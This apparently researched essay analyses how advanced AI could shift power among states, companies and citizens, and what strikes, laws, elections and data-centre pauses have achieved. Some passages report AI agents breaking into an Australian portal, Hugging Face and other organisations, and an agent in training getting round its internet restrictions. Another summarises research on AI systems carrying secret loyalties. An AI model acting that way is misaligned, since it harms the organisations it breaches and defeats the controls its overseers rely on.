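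Powell's work on disputed territory suggests that two states can keep adjusting their bargain without fighting when each gain adds only a little to one side's power. They may fight if one more step would bring a sudden jump, as capturing a mountain pass can. AI that can automate its own research could be such a step, so it would be a more sensible threshold than any particular size of model, though it would still be hard to observe from abroad. If the threshold is vague, a cautious government may stay well away from it, but an ambitious one may suspect that it doesn't exist.

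Critics worry most directly about *escalation*, because a government whose datacentres are failing may not know whether this is a limited warning or the start of a war. Fearon's analysis of first strikes shows how serious this could be. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. The first state has a 65% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40% chance if its rival does. It will therefore accept no less than 55 to hold back, while its rival, with a 60% chance when striking first, will accept no less than 50. These demands add up to 105, so under any peaceful division at least one state would gain by attacking first. If the tools that sabotage an AI project could also blind an army, preparing to use them would push states towards this situation.

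The threat may also encourage secrecy. A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its projects, move them underground or put them on military bases, which makes them harder to detect. For the arrangement to be stable, states would have to prove to each other that they are not making a bid for dominance, without revealing where they are vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors can fairly reply that the alternatives also carry a risk of war, because even a race without threats ends with one side afraid of the other's success.

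### Sharing the source of power

In Fearon's model, a rising state can have good reason to limit its own strength, because this may save it from attack. He sees an example in what European governments of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries called *compensation*. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

An AI leader could do something similar by giving other states advanced models, chips or a share in a joint project. If this kept a rival's chance of winning at 57% instead of 20%, the rival would have no reason to fight. The sharing works only if the leader can't take it back, so access that the leader could switch off would not be enough. A copy of the model on the rival's own computers would be harder to withdraw, though it would go out of date unless the rival could also develop the next version.

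Compensation can also go wrong by giving too much. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because they expected Stalin to use them to demand more. The Winter War followed. Similarly, an AI leader might fear that a rival would use shared chips to overtake it and then refuse to share anything in return, so talks could fail even if both sides were rational.

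*Middle powers*, countries with considerable wealth or industry but no leading AI developer, cannot threaten a superpower with war. Their most plausible way to influence one is to act together, for instance by building AI jointly, setting common conditions for access to their markets, or withholding goods that AI developers need. How well this works depends on whether they all supply the same thing.

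Suppose four countries each stand to lose 20 from a power shift. If they all make the same component, the leading state needs only one of them, so it can offer that country slightly more than 20. It may pay even less, because each country will suspect that another is about to accept. If each country makes something different that nobody else can supply, the leader has to pay all four, for a total of more than 80. A small coalition of indispensable suppliers is therefore stronger than a large coalition of interchangeable customers. This gives the Netherlands and Taiwan unusual influence, because Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories produce most of the world's most advanced chips. But both depend on the United States for their defence, and Washington could use that to put pressure on them.

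### Chip controls and the US–China dialogue

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It has tightened and relaxed the rules several times. This looks like an attempt to stop a rising power without fighting. China's economy has grown much faster than America's for decades, and the controls limit China's ability to turn that growth into AI and military strength.

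Beijing could instead see the United States as the rising actor in AI and China as the state about to fall behind. Controls that only slow China's catching up leave the balance roughly where it is, but if they make China fall further behind every year, they could turn an expected drop from 60% to 57% into a drop to 20%, which is large enough that a declining state fights. The same policy can therefore make Washington feel safer and give Beijing a reason to take risks.

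Whether the controls do this depends on how a gap between the two countries' models translates into power. If a Chinese model matches an American one some months later, China may be keeping up. But if AI speeds up its own development, the same lag would mean an ever larger difference in capability, as in the toy example of two economies on the same accelerating path. A government that looks only at the length of the lag could miss a large shift or overreact to a temporary one.

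Neither country has gone to war over the other's AI, which fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it. Both governments may expect a small shift in power, or they may expect a large one and think a nuclear war would be worse. China has instead used economic pressure of its own, tightening controls on rare earth exports in 2025 during a wider trade dispute. This suggests that states try milder measures first.

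In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agreement includes a channel for discussing AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November.

A channel of this kind could prevent some mistakes. The agent that broke into the Australian portal was not following anyone's orders. If it had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an attack by the United States. They might have believed a quick explanation if the American government could have backed it with records of what the agent had done.

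Talk alone does much less to solve the larger problem. Fearon analyses a simple negotiation between two states in which only the first knows how bad a war would be for it. Letting the first state tell the second changes neither the second's demand nor the risk of war, because every state would claim that it could bear a war. Likewise, the two governments could assure each other that they are not seeking dominance, but each would have to assume that the other would say so even if it were false.

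Inspections, or limits that each side could check for itself, would be more convincing because they are harder to fake. But they would only show what a rival is doing now, and would not bind it to be generous after it had pulled ahead. A lasting agreement would therefore also have to keep either side from pulling far ahead, or give the side that falls behind something the leader could not take back.

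## Whether opponents keep the means to resist

The fifth premise of the optimistic argument is that threatened actors will have some way to make the rising actor stop. They need one even if they foresee the shift in power, unite against it and refuse every bribe. Most of their present means work because somebody needs these actors or because other people will carry out their decisions, and AI could change both.

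### What gives each means its force

| Means | Who holds it | Why it works now | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld labour | Workers | Output stops, and employers can't quickly find replacements | AI does the work during a strike |
| Disobedience | Soldiers and officials | An order has no effect until people carry it out | Machines carry it out |
| Votes | Citizens | Officials and soldiers obey whoever wins | The winner has little control over the government's AI systems |
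| Courts | Judges and people who sue | Officials, banks and police enforce rulings | Nobody has to cooperate with a ruling for the government to function |
| Taxes | Citizens and companies | The state needs the money, and most people pay voluntarily | A few AI companies supply most of the revenue |
| Ownership | Investors and landowners | Courts and police protect property | Rulers no longer need investors' money |
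| Chips and electricity | Chipmakers, power companies and governments | AI can't run without them, and new plants take years to build | The rising actor acquires its own supply |

Votes, courts and ownership all depend on other people's obedience. A judge has no soldiers, so a president who ignores a ruling is in trouble only if officials and officers refuse to follow him. If AI replaced those officials and officers, it would also weaken judges, voters and investors, even if it replaced none of them.

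A leader can weaken these checks even without AI. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

How much AI weakens strikes depends on which tasks it takes over. Suppose 1,000 employees produce goods worth 100 a day, and AI learns to do 80% of their work. If the tasks don't depend on one another, like answering customers' letters, a strike now costs the company only 20 a day. If the remaining 200 employees repair the machines that everything else depends on, a strike still costs 100. Those 200 are then in a stronger position, because each matters more than before. But the company also has fewer people to win over, and could offer each five times as much for the same total.

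### AI in place of soldiers and officials

*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, argues that AI could let a very small group seize power even in an established democracy. Today such a group would need soldiers, who might refuse. Davidson told AXRP that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. A leader with sufficiently capable AI might not have to persuade them.

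The study identifies three risk factors, which can reinforce one another. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him, or AI systems could have secret loyalties. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons research or hacking.

All three depend on AI much more capable than anything available when the study came out in April 2025. At that time, it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. According to the study, this would probably become easier if AI systems took over developing new models, because fewer employees would be around to notice.

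Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to preserve someone's ability to refuse. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to reject requests to insert secret loyalties. No single person would control enough military AI to overthrow a government, and armed forces would use systems from several developers. Outside auditors would inspect models and their training data. Security rules would apply to senior executives as well as junior staff, and legislatures and oversight bodies would get access to powerful models of their own.

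A determined leader might remove many of these protections. But a government can't change a supplier's terms of service alone, and other powerful people would object to losing their share of control. *AI-enabled coups* also suggests that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts. It concludes that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them began at once. That is hopeful, because it relies on powerful people accepting limits before they know whether they would benefit from breaking them.

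Armed forces may be too cautious to let any of this happen, since they understand why a chain of command matters and test what they buy. According to the study, military competition or a sudden crisis will probably rush the decision despite this caution.

Caution might not help much anyway. An officer who worries about unreliable machines will want them to do as they are told. Designers of today's military AI make it follow instructions and leave human operators responsible for obeying the law. A machine that judged whether an order was lawful might seem more dangerous to that officer because it could refuse a proper order in battle. An army could therefore be very careful about safety and still give up the protection against a coup that comes from people refusing orders. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that current American law might even allow the military to program robots to simply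 obey the president.

Automation may also be slower than the argument requires. *AI-enabled coups* cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, a new ruler would still need people to run farms, hospitals and power stations, just as Ghana's military regime needed the rest of society. The limits of automation therefore protect better against a long dictatorship than against a coup, because running a country takes far more people than seizing its government.

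### Governments that no longer need their citizens

People could also lose their means of resistance without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, distinguishes two ways people keep institutions working for them. They do it deliberately when they vote or boycott a company, and they also do it without trying, because institutions need human labour and thought. The second way is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it.

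States have educated their citizens and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. In the United States, payments for labour have equalled about 60% of economic output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, that share would fall, and rulers would lose less by neglecting their citizens.

Suppose a policy would be worth 3 to a country's rulers but would make citizens 10% less productive. If taxes on citizens bring in 80, the policy would cost the government 8, and even selfish rulers would reject it. If AI companies supply most of the revenue and citizens only 20, it would cost 2, and the same rulers would adopt it.

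Elections could continue throughout this change but constrain governments so weakly that rulers would have little to gain from abolishing them. Politicians would still make the decisions in name, but they might rely on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. If every party chose from similar options drafted by the same systems, a change of government would make little difference. Citizens might struggle to understand what the government was doing, and officials might need another AI system's help to review an AI decision. A government that broke its promises would also have less to fear from protests and strikes between elections.

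Some remedies could make the problem worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on the state at a time when the state depended less on them. Rules that reserve important decisions for people would cost money, so companies would have a reason to evade them. A country that adopted such rules alone could also fall behind its rivals. *Gradual Disempowerment* regards such rules mostly as temporary measures and warns that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop people from gradually losing power.

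Political rights may depend less on economic usefulness than the argument implies. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are careful not to offend them because they vote, so votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But retired people live in countries that still need millions of other workers, officials and soldiers. Their experience can't show whether elections would protect anyone in a country that needed almost no people to do those jobs.

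### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička objects that accounts like this one describe only the feedback that makes matters worse and omit reactions that could slow or reverse the process, such as mass movements and political conflict. He imagines that people whose income depends on AI might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by a bloc of those who had lost work or independence. Many of the people losing work would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines displaced.

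He also expects countries to differ. The European Union's strong social protections might help it absorb job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party might control both the use of AI and public debate about it. This counts against the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the loss of power would be global.

Jedlička's criticism mainly weakens the assumption that people would drift into powerlessness without much organised opposition. That makes it more believable that threatened actors will want to stop the shift and will act together, which are the second and third premises of the optimistic argument. It supports the fifth premise much less, because much of a revolt's force comes from the rulers' need for the people revolting, and he gives no strong reason to think that this need will last. If serious resistance were 90% likely but had only a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance of resistance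 stopping the shift would be 18%.

Jedlička acknowledges that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI and that the outcome of a larger conflict is uncertain. The Luddites' resistance failed, and a revolt that the authorities suppress could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently.

Revolts are hard to predict partly because people wait to see how many others join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the riot stops at a single person. Two almost identical crowds can therefore behave very differently, and a government that wants to prevent unrest may need to deter only a few early joiners.

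### Facial recognition and unrest in China

China's police forces began buying facial-recognition AI on a large scale in the 2010s. To measure its effect on unrest, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

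Simply comparing places with more and less AI could make AI seem to cause unrest, because unrest leads the police to buy it. When unrest in a prefecture, a large administrative district, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), police purchases of AI in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Beraja and colleagues used weather to get around this problem. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, certain kinds of local weather made unrest more likely to spread to a prefecture. The researchers tested whether the same weather had less effect in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI.

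An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the same increase reduced it by about half, although cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies didn't reduce unrest, so it is less likely that the result for police AI simply reflects more modern governments in the places that had more of it.

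Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, real example of AI reducing the number of people a government needs to keep control. The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after a company won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Spending on political control therefore helped fund better AI, some of which the government could then buy.

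The evidence has limits. Although the weather was outside anyone's control, the police chose how much AI to buy, so places with more AI may have differed in ways that the tests missed. The main result is also statistically weak in the simplest analysis, though somewhat stronger after accounting for differences in population. Fewer reports of unrest also don't necessarily mean that people were less angry.

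Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. In their results, most of the weather's effect on unrest remained unless the police had bought both AI and cameras. The data end in 2020, so they offer little evidence about how newer AI systems could affect strikes, elections or disobedience inside the police. The study does establish fairly well that a government can buy AI to control its citizens and get some of the control it wanted.

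### Acting before leverage runs out

Workers have the most leverage before AI can do their jobs, but few of them feel threatened then. By the time the threat is obvious, a strike may no longer cost their employer much.

Suppose leverage falls steadily from 100% to nothing over ten years, while the share of people who are ready to resist rises from nothing to 100%. If the force of resistance in year $t$ is the product of the two, it is

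$$R(t) = \left(1 - \frac{t}{10}\right)\frac{t}{10}.$$

This peaks at 25% after five years. After ten years, everyone is ready to resist but nobody has any leverage left. The table shows how the peak changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Highest force of resistance | Year it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 5 |
| People become ready three years later | 12% | 6.5 |
| People become ready three years sooner | 42% | 3.5 |
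| Leverage takes 20 years to disappear | 50% | 10 |

Earlier warning and slower automation both help opponents a good deal. Their actual leverage is unlikely to fall steadily, and it could collapse suddenly if one new AI system took over several kinds of essential work.

If Jedlička is right that the mere expectation of advanced AI could set off a conflict, people might be ready to act while governments and companies still need them. But acting early is also risky, because workers who lose months of wages striking against a threat that doesn't arrive on time may ignore the next warning.

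People who are losing leverage can use what remains to gain something that lasts longer. A union could end a strike in return for a legal right to approve further automation, though that right would do little if nobody later enforced it. *AI-enabled coups* similarly warns that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can really help someone planning a coup. It adds that a leader will find it harder to justify removing safeguards that have already proved cheap and useful.

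### Which means would last longest

Control of chips and electricity will probably outlast most other means of resistance, because better software can reduce how much of them AI needs but cannot eliminate the need. Fewer people have this control than any other means of resistance. Most of it belongs to companies and governments, some of which may be rising actors themselves or may sell to one. Ordinary people have a small share, as technicians who maintain power lines or residents who can object to a new datacentre.

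Manual workers would lose their extra leverage once robots could do their work, and investors would keep their property only as long as the government chose to protect it.

Votes and courts could last long after human labour stops being useful, but only if the machines that replace officials and soldiers also obey the law. An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders could do what a conscientious officer does now, and do it in every post. But whoever can rewrite its instructions can remove all those refusals at once. Any soldier in an army of 100,000 might refuse an order, whereas a handful of engineers might control how a whole army of identical machines responds. Votes and courts would be secure only if several independent institutions had to approve any change to the instructions.

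AI might also help large groups act together. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, as well as tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. In the earlier example, ten million workers could each pay $10 for a campaign to limit AI companies. AI delegates could find these workers, negotiate on their behalf and collect pledges that take effect only if enough people sign. Nobody would then risk paying for a campaign that never started. But a worker who expected enough others to sign might still be tempted to keep the $10 and let them pay for the campaign.

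These tools would be most valuable to people whose cooperation is still needed. Some officials might each be willing to refuse an unlawful order if their colleagues did too, and the tools could let them learn of this shared willingness in advance. Workers whom AI can already replace would achieve little with even a perfectly organised strike, though they could still organise as voters.

Who ran the delegates would also matter. If a union's delegates ran on a rising actor's computers, that actor could potentially read the union's plans, bias the delegates' advice or cut off the service on the day of a strike. The union could instead run a weaker model on its own machines, but it would then be negotiating against a company that had kept the best model for itself.

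## What attempts to stop or slow AI have achieved

Since 2023, writers, dockworkers, state governments, local residents and staff at AI companies have tried to stop or slow some part of the spread of AI. Several of them won something, and nearly all of what they won concerns how people may use AI, such as who has to approve a dismissal or where a company may build a data centre. No campaign has yet forced the companies that control the most advanced systems to give up or share that control.

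Rules about how AI is used can still affect a power shift indirectly. If a rule keeps people in jobs that others depend on, those workers also keep the ability to strike later.

### Two strikes over automation

The contract that Hollywood's writers won in 2023 limits studios' use of AI but does not ban it. A studio can't count an AI system as a writer, which protects writers' credit and pay. It also can't make a writer use AI, and it has to tell a writer if any material it provides came from AI. The two sides did not settle whether anyone could train AI on writers' scripts, and the union only reserved its right to object.

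The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 had foreseen that studios would use AI to generate a rough script and pay a writer less to fix it. Actors joined them on strike that July with their own demands about AI, and the studios could film very little without either group.

The contract placed no duties on AI companies, which had never signed it. In December 2024 the union complained to the studios that AI companies had trained models on writers' work and that the studios had done nothing about it. Disney and Universal did sue the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025, but to defend characters they own. The contract also lasted only three years, so the union had to bargain over AI again in 2026.

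Dockworkers on the east and Gulf coasts of the United States started from a stronger position, because their previous contract already banned fully automated terminals. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off talks with employers in June 2024, saying that a terminal operator was processing lorries at Mobile, Alabama, without its members. About 45,000 dockworkers struck for three days that October, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, took their side in December. The six-year contract that followed keeps the ban on full automation until 2030 but lets ports add partly automated equipment on terms that protect jobs.

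Both unions could stop work that employers needed immediately. Their contracts also covered most of their industries, so employers could accept limits on automation without fearing that domestic rivals would ignore them. But the dockworkers' dispute was mostly about cranes and gates, not advanced AI, and neither union was bargaining with an AI developer.

### California's law on dismissal by software

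Most workers have no union that can shut down an industry, so they depend more on legislators. On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on AI at work. One of them, the No Robo Bosses Act, is narrower than CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes. The article calls it a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

The California rule applies when an employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. A person must then corroborate the software's output using the information behind it or other evidence, such as witness interviews, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. If that person can't do so, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on software and describe the employee's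 data on request.

The unions behind the law accepted much less than they had first sought. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, protected independent contractors as well as employees, and usually required employers to give notice before using the software.

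Legislators then weakened its successor, SB 947, as well. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) analyses the June text, which still protected contractors and required an independent investigation of the software's output. The state's federation of labour unions sponsored the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce led a broad group of businesses against it. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the final law leaves out contractors, including drivers whom an app can cut off from work. An early version let workers sue for damages, but only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final one. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

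Under California's ban on firing by software, a company can still replace an employee with AI as long as a person makes the decision (ITPro, *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, 2026). The law therefore protects people from careless use of software much better than from losing their leverage.

A companion law may give workers more warning. From January 2027, employers who announce mass layoffs caused wholly or substantially by automation must name the jobs and the functions that machines are taking over, and the state will publish summaries. Workers elsewhere could then see which jobs are being cut before their own employer acts. The rules on dismissal don't start until July 2027, so nobody can yet say how well they work.

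### The fight over state laws

California could pass these laws only because Congress had not stopped it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a tax and spending bill. State officials, who stood to lose a power they already had, quickly objected. They included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, whose own party had written the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

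Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had briefly accepted a five-year version of the ban with exceptions. When she withdrew her support, the ban's backers could see they had lost, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to pass it, voted to remove it.

Still, this is the clearest case of politicians defending their own authority over AI. They acted before the ban took effect, worked across party lines, and had enough votes. Their victory preserved the states' ability to regulate AI but did not itself restrain any company.

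The ban's supporters tried again in late 2025 but failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) reported that some of the president's prominent allies objected to his position. Conservative groups concerned with families and children wanted more limits on AI.

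The states have to defeat every industry attempt to have Congress ban state AI rules. A later Congress could repeal a ban, but by then companies would have had years without those rules.

### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

Both sides also tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress through *super PACs*, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes how two rival networks of these committees began. One, Leading the Future, wants federal rules to replace state ones. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded the other, Public First, to support candidates who favour regulation.

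The results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the donor figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million that its fundraising arm had raised |
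| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. If, for example, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, about 38 of them would have won even if its money had no effect. Most of its candidates in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

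Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, was its first target. In late 2025 Weigel thought the attacks were helping Bores by making him better known. But Bores lost his primary in June 2026, even though Public First had spent almost twice as much supporting him as its rival had spent opposing him. One race isn't enough to tell what decided the result, but it shows that the side with more money can lose.

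Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote an important state AI law. Voters also seemed increasingly hostile to the industry. Two-thirds said in an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit), and 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice in polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation. But before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted polls in which voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes. People may call an issue important when a pollster names it and still vote mainly on something else.

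The wider results are also hard to credit to AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents the election as a rejection of the industry's donors and describes how Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres. But it also mentions that national conditions strongly favoured the Democrats and helped them win in places where they had seemed to have no chance. Darline Graham, a Republican senator whom Leading the Future supported, lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She might well have lost even without the industry's money or any argument about AI.

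The networks adjusted before polling day. HR NEWS cites an analysis by the news site The Intercept, which found that the two largest had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Candidates in safe seats will still vote on AI in the new Congress, and many have reason to be grateful to Leading the Future. The network would also succeed if fear of becoming the next Bores kept a legislator from sponsoring an AI law, though election results would not show this.

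Public First is an awkward ally for people who fear a concentration of power, because its largest known donor, Anthropic, builds some of the most advanced AI in the world. Anthropic may sincerely want rules that bind it too, but it has little reason to fund a campaign for rules that would take away its control of its best models. Both networks promote AI and rely mostly on technology money, as NDTV Profit points out, so much of the contest was between two parts of the same industry.

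### The pause on data centres in Texas

Opponents of data centres did better with voters than either network. Communities in ten states voted on 41 ballot measures about data centres, and all but one of the votes restricted the industry, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). The campaigners included both Democrats and Republicans, and were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and noise.

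Texas is the most important case because it has about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Local officials acted first. In May 2026 the commissioners of Hill County, near Dallas, paused new projects after hours of hostile testimony from residents. One commissioner complained that developers were "coming faster than we can keep up with", according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026).

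On 3 August, while running for re-election, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had spent years attracting the industry, ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects. Companies, mostly data-centre developers, had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), postponed the study that would have determined how much power the first group of projects could have.

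The order had large gaps. It probably exempted projects in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). It probably also exempted projects that would generate all their own power and never connect to the grid. The second exemption favours companies that can afford to build a power station, which probably include the leading AI developers. A pause meant to restrain the industry could so have given its largest companies an advantage over smaller rivals.

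Critics on both sides doubted that Abbott was serious. The campaign group Public Citizen pointed out in *Abbott's Latest Data Center Declaration Is a Faux Pause* that the audit had no deadline. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that the state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, wanted the legislature to pass stricter laws. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reports that Abbott extended the order in September, telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres too. In October campaigners noticed that an automated system was still approving some data centres. The regulator suspended those permits and made developers file on paper.

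On 3 November Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium. The environmental regulator began processing permits again that month, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott's office had told the regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the regulator soon approved an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. The state had not yet published the audit's findings, which ERCOT planned to present on 10 December.

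The pause seems to have made data-centre developers more willing to give the state information. Before Abbott's order, the state's utility regulator asked 377 data-centre firms about their use of water and electricity, and 28 replied, or about 7%. Once projects risked losing their connection to the grid, ERCOT received answers about 93% of the 465 it asked about. The two surveys covered different groups, but the large difference suggests that the threat worked. The state also asked who owned and controlled each project, which is more relevant to who holds power than questions about water or noise.

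Hinojosa can probably renew the moratorium by herself when she takes office in January 2027. To end tax breaks, she would need the agreement of the state Senate, where Republicans still have a majority. Members of the agencies that would carry out her orders serve six-year terms. According to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, she said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval. Suppose a moratorium delayed all the other Texas projects by a year, and that they made up half the state's planned construction. If half of those moved to other states, the delay would affect only about 6% of the national total.

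Late supporters may also weaken a campaign. In July 2026 four legislators in New Mexico proposed a moratorium on large data centres, and colleagues told them it had no chance. By December the incoming governor and many more legislators supported one, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The new supporters included Nathan Small, an early backer of a 1,400-acre New Mexico site that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original four, fears that such allies will dilute the rules that follow the pause. Small says he is responding to his constituents. Both could be right, since a politician who follows public opinion may want the mildest law that will satisfy voters.

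### Pauses that AI companies chose

AI companies have stopped some of their own work, but for different reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a planned release.

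These pauses were more than symbolic because they delayed the companies' work. But no union, legislature or rival forced the companies to stop, and each decided for itself when it was safe to continue. OpenAI ended its first pause within weeks and released a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. A pause that lets engineers make AI more obedient could even help an actor gaining power through AI who had held back for fear of losing control of it.

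Employees may have had some influence. In July, AI company staff issued a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same. The similar titles suggest a connection, but they don't show that the letter changed anyone's mind. The break-ins are a simpler explanation for the pauses. Evaluators inside the companies could warn outsiders earlier of a dangerous concentration of power, if they look for it and are allowed to report it.

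On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on controlling the risks of the companies' AI. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but is voluntary and unenforceable in court. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) repeats a description of it as "morally binding" and lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia. Nobody signed on behalf of workers, Congress or the states. Newsom signed California's laws a day later and complained about the lack of federal ones.

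### How the cases compare

The table covers the cases in which people outside the AI companies tried to protect their own position.

| Who stood to lose | What they foresaw | Allies | Opponents | Result | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers | Lower pay for fixing AI scripts | Actors | Studios | Contract limits on AI | The two sides, at each renewal |
| Dockworkers | Machines doing their jobs | Donald Trump | Port employers | Full automation banned until 2030 | The two sides, at each renewal |
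| California employees | Dismissal by faulty software | Unions and advocacy groups | Business groups | A human check on some dismissals | The legislature or Congress |
| State governments | Loss of their power to regulate AI | Both parties in the Senate | The AI industry and the White House | No federal ban in 2025 | Congress |
| Texas residents | Higher bills, less water, more noise | Voters in both parties | Developers | A partial pause | The governor |

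All these groups acted against a loss that was close and easy to describe. They didn't need a theory of AI to understand a crane without an operator or a bill to cancel state laws. This supports the optimistic argument about visible losses, but it gives much less reason for optimism about a company that slowly becomes indispensable to a government.

The last column matters as much as the result. Abbott could end his pause without asking the people who had demanded it, and OpenAI could do the same with its own. The dockworkers' employers, by contrast, can't automate fully before 2030 unless the union agrees. A modest but binding gain may therefore be worth more than a dramatic one that the other side can withdraw. But in 2030 the dockworkers' protection will depend on their ability to close the ports again, so the jobs they keep until then are part of what they won.

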